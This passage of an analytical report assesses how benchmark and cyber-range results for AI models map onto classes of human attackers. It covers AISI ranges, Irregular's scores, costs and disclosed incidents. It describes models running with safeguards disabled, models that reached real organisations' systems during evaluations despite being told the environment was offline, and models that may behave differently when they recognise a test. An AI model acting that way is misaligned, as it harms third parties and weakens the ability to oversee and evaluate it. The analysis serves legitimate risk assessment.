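Two other assumptions matter more than they did in 2025. SaferAI assumed that attackers had full use of a model's abilities, because they could often get around its safeguards. It suggests multiplying the estimate by the chance that an attacker gets such access, which would now produce very different estimates for a restricted model like Astra and an open-weight model of similar ability. SaferAI also left out any improvement in defences. In BountyBench's early results, the best agents could repair 90% of the flaws they were shown, which is a reason to include it.

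### Thresholds based on probability

A group at the University of California, Berkeley, wants to use similar methods to decide when a model's risk has become unacceptable. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) reviewed the thresholds that AI developers had set for themselves and found that most relied on vague words such as "meaningful" and treated risk as binary.

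One of Meta's thresholds depends directly on a competition tier. Meta wants to prevent the automated takeover of a well-protected corporate network, and it lists reliable success on complex CTF challenges at a professional level as the ability that makes this possible. A model could have that ability and still be unable to carry out the takeover. The developer Magic instead describes an attacker, a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing and has a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure. Magic's test is clearer, although one student with an OC3 budget doesn't fit any of RAND's levels.

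Jackson and colleagues propose replacing such thresholds with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked variables where each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that point to it. SaferAI's models are also Bayesian networks, and they start from benchmark results. The Berkeley proposal would add other evidence, such as reports of real attacks, tests of defences and studies of how people respond to deception, and would recalculate the risk whenever new evidence arrived. Users could also reason backwards from an attack to its likely causes, which SaferAI's simplified networks can't do in general.

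Jackson and colleagues use phishing as their example. One variable describes how well AI writes, another how well email filters work, and together they affect whether an employee opens a malicious message. They cite an experiment in which fully automated AI phishing got 54% of its targets to click, about the same as human experts and far above the 12% for traditional phishing. This is much better evidence about deception than a Cybench score. But the experiment tested models from 2024, and without a series of such experiments nobody can say how well the next model would do. SaferAI chose benchmarks partly because they make such forecasts possible.

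The Berkeley phishing network is only an illustration, and Jackson and colleagues conclude that no standard method yet exists for turning test results into probabilities. SaferAI instead used the judgement of real and simulated experts. One of the checks the Berkeley group proposes would test such judgements against events by giving a network the evidence available before a known campaign, such as the GTG-1002 espionage operation, and seeing whether it would have predicted that campaign. The same check could be applied to SaferAI's models.

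Even a network that passed would not determine where to set a threshold. Suppose a regulator decided that losses from OC3 attacks on small businesses must not exceed $500 million a year. SaferAI's range for the models of October 2025 runs from $8.8 million, well below that limit, to $1.75 billion, well above it. The regulator would have to choose how large a chance of exceeding the limit to accept. Jackson and colleagues consider that a question for society rather than for statistics.

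## Do tests on networks and real software give a better match?

Irregular writes that frontier models reportedly went from single-digit scores to practically 100% in about two years on Cybench, one of SaferAI's two benchmarks. Testers have turned to larger tests, in which a model attacks a whole simulated network or looks for flaws in real products. These tests cover more of the attack chain than contest challenges do, so they might be better evidence of which attackers a model resembles.

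### From challenges to networks

AISI started with contest challenges too. In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explained why the institute wanted something else. Most challenges run on Linux servers, so they don't test skills on Windows. Their few machines usually sit on a flat network where each can reach all the others, with hardly any false leads and rarely any monitoring to avoid. Ghanem added that much of the reconnaissance in a real attack is too boring to give to contest players, although it may be where attackers get stuck.

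AISI therefore builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model can attempt a whole multi-step attack. One range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines on four subnets, and the attack takes 32 steps from reconnaissance to control of the network. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. A later version finished it in 6 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. That version was also the first to finish Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an industrial control system, and did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

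In its earlier failure on Cooling Tower, Mythos Preview got stuck in the office-computer part of the range and never reached the industrial equipment. The result therefore didn't show whether the model could attack a factory.

Finishing either range does not show which class of attacker a model matches. The twenty hours needed for The Last Ones are an eighth of the 160 hours that a lone OC2 attacker could work over four weeks, so a ransomware gang, a state contractor and a competent security tester could all plausibly finish it. The attack also begins with access to the network, AISI planted the weaknesses, and a model faces no consequences for setting off an alarm. Patience and stealth, which help distinguish one class of attacker from another, therefore make little difference to the result.

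These tests are cheap to run. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts a full-length run at roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model that doesn't get as far.

### Zero Energy

On 1 December 2026 the institute published results from a much harder range, Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) covers three OpenAI models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra. The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review its security design. Unlike The Last Ones, it has no planted way in.

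In *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, Zorz (2026) reports that the company manages its accounts and permissions with Microsoft's Active Directory, split into three separate forests, one each for corporate, management and research systems. Administrators have to use a dedicated workstation for their most sensitive work, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and security software runs on the machines. Each model started on a Linux machine connected to the network, with no login for any of the company's domains. It had to recover the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) for the research domain's built-in administrator account. The testers told it only this objective.

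| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Some coverage contrasted those five hours with the five months spent building the network, but *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) rightly objects that building a network and breaking into it are different jobs. Twelve successes in 12 runs also leave some doubt about reliability, because a model with a true success rate of 78% would manage that about one time in 20.

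How the Astra models got in is more relevant to attacker classes than how fast they did it. They formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, using knowledge of cryptography and operating system internals. AISI had not seen this in its earlier ranges. The Defense Science Board and STIX both reserve their upper levels for attackers who go beyond known methods. On that criterion alone, the Astra models would rank well above a ransomware gang that uses only stolen passwords and unpatched flaws.

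GPT-5.6 Sol's result on a weakly defended network was a poor guide to its performance on a better defended one. The Decoder reports that the model had the best result on the weakly defended range, The Last Ones, ahead of Claude Mythos 5, but failed every attempt at the better defended Zero Energy. AISI thinks it might have succeeded there with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

### What the range left out

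AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled. The results therefore apply to someone who has bypassed those safeguards or has approval to work without some of them, not to an ordinary subscriber. OpenAI says it released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for people who want broader access.

The models also started with more access than AISI intended. A mistake in the network's configuration let them reach protected internal services without first compromising the outward-facing machines. Thesis9 reports that AISI described this as "assumed compromise", as if the attacker already had a foothold. For now, Zero Energy is therefore much better evidence about moving through a network than about breaking into one. The next version of the range will test starting outside the network and starting inside it separately.

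Several protections were also missing. AISI turned off a set of Windows defences, including a feature that guards stored credentials, because it didn't work well with the virtual machines. The software patches dated from before September 2026. The network was small and had no cloud services, which Zorz notes is unusual for a company today. It also had no real users, so a model had nobody to trick but less clutter to search through.

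The most important omission was a security team. Automated protection ran on the machines, but nobody watched the alerts or responded to them. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) describes two attacks by testers from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, who got initial access to both organisations. A water facility quickly detected them and shut the attack down, while a government organisation failed to act on its security alerts. The same testers would seem much less capable if judged only by their attack on the water facility than if judged only by their attack on the government organisation.

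AISI calls the Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling", because better tools, bigger budgets or a person steering the model could improve them. That fairly describes the models' ability in this environment, but they might do worse against a monitored company, where a security team could stop a 15-hour intrusion in its second hour.

These results do not identify a class. AISI says they support OpenAI's "Critical" rating, but that rating doesn't refer to a class of attacker. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. The range also supplied a target, an objective and a network connection, all of which a real attacker would have had to find. An OC3 syndicate and a student with the same unrestricted model would probably get the same score on Zero Energy.

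### Real software and an uneven profile

GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%) on real systems in FrontierCyber, one of Irregular's test suites. Irregular also ran CyScenarioBench, which tests whole multi-stage operations, including recovery from failed steps, and the Atomic Challenges, which are small, well-defined tasks.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
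| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| Atomic: network attack | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic: vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
| Atomic: evasion | 51% | 52% |

The FrontierCyber tiers are based on predicted difficulty, which matched the models' results poorly. GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on Easy, Medium and Hard challenges, and GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Only the Elite tier clearly stopped both models. Since the tiers don't reliably track how hard the challenges are for a model, they can hardly show which human attacker the model is like.

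GPT-6 Astra also scored 100% on small exploitation tasks but solved well under half of the challenges on real products. That gap is some measure of how much easier a problem becomes once someone has defined it, as a contest organiser does for the players.

The oddest part of the profile is the evasion score, which barely changed between the two models while success on whole operations more than doubled. Human attackers are uneven too, but the classes are defined on the assumption that their skills improve roughly together. A human attacker who could find zero-days in a widely used database, as GPT-6 Astra did, would normally have had years to learn how intruders get caught.

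Any single label therefore misdescribes the model. "Expert" fits its exploit work but would lead a defender to expect an intruder who is very hard to spot. "Mid-level criminal" is closer to its skill at evasion, but a software company that relied on that label might put off fixing flaws the model can already find. An average would misstate both skills. Defenders need separate scores for exploit work and evasion, because a good monitoring team helps more against this model than against a human expert with the same exploit skill.

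Even the zero-days varied in usefulness. The database flaw let an attacker who could reach the server run commands on it. A browser flaw worked only inside the affected process, and Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, so a complete attack would need a second flaw to escape the sandbox. On an up-to-date phone, the model found a way for an app with permission to read text messages to change or delete them. How useful each one is depends on the victim's equipment and the attacker's goal.

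### Scoring a whole operation

Irregular has also extended SOLVE, its difficulty score for single challenges, to cover scenarios. Irregular calls the new version SOLVE+ and adds four capabilities to vulnerability research and exploit development:

- intelligence gathering and reconnaissance
- operational security, which includes staying hidden
- social engineering
- planning and orchestration

An evaluator first divides the scenario into steps, then scores each step from 0 to 10 on every capability except planning. With c₁ to c₅ as the five capability scores, the score for a step is:

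step = ln(e^c₁ + e^c₂ + e^c₃ + e^c₄ + e^c₅ − 4)

The "− 4" stops capabilities that score 0 from adding anything. As in SOLVE, the hardest part dominates. If a step scores 3.0 for exploit development and 1.9 for operational security, it comes out at 3.2. Irregular then combines the step scores s₁ to sₙ in the same way and adds a fifth of the planning score:

scenario = planning ÷ 5 + ln(e^s₁ + … + e^sₙ − (n − 1))

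Planning can therefore add at most two points. Irregular describes this limit as its current best estimate.

Irregular's worked example is directly relevant to attacker classes because it scores an exercise based on the known methods of a real group. The group is APT29, which analysts widely attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service, and MITRE published the exercise, which has ten steps. A victim opens a disguised file, and the attackers take what they can reach. If the victim looks valuable, they return with tools that are harder to detect, steal passwords and move to a second machine. Irregular scored the move to a second machine at 3.4, the highest of the ten steps. It scored the whole scenario at 5.4, including about 0.8 for planning.

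Every step is therefore in the "easy" band and the whole operation is in the "medium" band, which an experienced researcher should be able to manage, yet the group behind it works for one of the world's most capable states. The score may still be right, because the exercise uses methods that investigators have already exposed, and SOLVE+ leaves out malware development and anything physical. But a model that completed the exercise would have reproduced some of APT29's past behaviour without matching the group's resources or its best work. A low score would also be a bad reason to dismiss APT29.

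Irregular suggests also reading the scores as uplift. If a model completes a step that normally takes an expert, it gives expert-level ability to whoever operates it, and the uplift is the gap between that and what the person could do alone. Asking how much uplift a model gives is better than asking which attacker it resembles, because the answer changes with the user. But users may direct the model badly and get less from it, as players often did in the contest that Tang and colleagues ran. The definition also assigns no uplift to an expert who could already do every step, even if the model reduces a month's work to an afternoon.

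### Skill without the staff

Attacker classes combine skill with other resources because the two used to go together in human groups. An organisation that wanted ten good hackers had to find, pay and manage them, so its technical strength was some evidence of its funding and management. This is why RAND's OC3 class combines ten experienced professionals with several months and a budget of $1 million.

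RAND's scale groups technical skill with money and time, but an AI model can separate them. GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy cost a median of $168 and took a median of 15.4 hours. RAND's OC1 attacker, an amateur with several days and up to $1,000, could pay for five consecutive runs of that length and finish in just over three days. That is the lowest level of the scale in money and time, but the technical skill involved is far above the lowest level. The amateur's operation could be placed at a higher level, but the level would then be almost no guide to the person running it.

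Copies of a model can also work at the same time. At the Zero Energy rate of about $11 an hour, 10,400 hours of model work, as many as ten OC3 professionals put in over six months, would cost about $113,000, a ninth of the OC3 budget. Nobody has shown that a model accomplishes as much in an hour as a professional, and ten copies of one model may all miss something that ten people with different backgrounds might catch. Still, an attacker can start a thousand copies one day and stop them the next, while no criminal gang can hire and fire people that quickly.

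The model's user still supplies the motive for an attack, chooses the victim, decides what to steal and has to turn it into money or intelligence. In the GTG-1002 campaign, people did this while Claude did most of the technical work. Some users also have access, such as a colleague's password, or protection from a government that won't prosecute them. These differences mattered less when the attacker couldn't write an exploit. With the same model available to everyone, they account for more of the variation between attackers.

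Access to the model is another such difference. OpenAI's vetting only partly restricts attackers, since Martin reports an NCSC warning that they combine widely available hacking frameworks, originally meant for security testing, with cheap open models or with commercial models accessed through illegal resellers. An attacker's class may soon depend partly on which model they can get, and no scale in use includes that.

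### When tests reached real companies

In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real-world systems during security evaluations. In most cases they used basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026).

Siddik (2026), in *Cyber-Capable AI Agents*, compares OpenAI's disclosure about the break-in at Hugging Face with Anthropic's first review. That review described three incidents in which models working in another company's CTF environment reached the internet and accessed real organisations' systems, although their instructions described the environment as an offline simulation. Siddik warns against merging the cases because their environments, routes and consequences all differed.

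The Anthropic incidents weaken a common objection to contest results, that skill on prepared targets might not carry over to real ones. In these incidents, the models' skill carried over to real targets during a capture-the-flag exercise. No one had set out to attack the victims, and they had not planted any flaws for the models to find.

These incidents are poor evidence about attacker class, though. An intrusion that relies on an exposed password doesn't take professional-level exploit skill, and Lapsus$ did worse damage with similar methods. There was also no attacker in the usual sense. NIST's scale for intent, for example, is based on what the adversary wants from the victim, but in the OpenAI case the model was pursuing the goal of an evaluation. The developers supplied the computing power. An investigator at one of the affected companies who had only the logs might reasonably have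 suspected a criminal.

The incidents also don't give a success rate, because developers disclosed the tests in which something went wrong, and there is no public count of tests in which a model had the same opportunity but left real systems alone, or tried and failed.

### Do contest results understate the risk?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warns that a model's performance in tests before release does not reliably predict its usefulness or risk in the real world. A model may score too high if it has seen the test questions in training. Testers may also miss a dangerous ability if the model can tell a test from real use and behaves differently when tested.

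Whether these tests overstate or understate a model's danger depends a good deal on the victim. Contest challenges and cyber ranges leave out the defenders, so they make a model look more dangerous to a well-guarded target than it is. They also measure success per task, which may understate the danger from attackers who can run many copies of a model cheaply and care more about the total number of successes.

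If an intrusion required an agent to stay hidden at five points, with a 52% chance at each, the agent would get through all five about 4% of the time. This is only an illustration, because Irregular's evasion score is an average over tasks. Those odds would be far too low for a spy who needs to get into one particular ministry, and the failed attempts would alert the ministry. But if each attempt cost the same as a median Zero Energy run, a criminal could attack 50 companies for $8,400, within the OC2 budget, and expect to get into about two of them. The failed attempts would do the criminal little harm unless the police investigated.

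Contest results therefore probably understate the risk to the many organisations with ordinary defences and overstate it for the few with very good ones. The NCSC's warnings are consistent with this. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, said in November that AI had not created new ways to attack, but that people could now find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses at a scale "once unimaginable" (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). At that point experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the number of flaws being found. Three weeks later the agency reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September.
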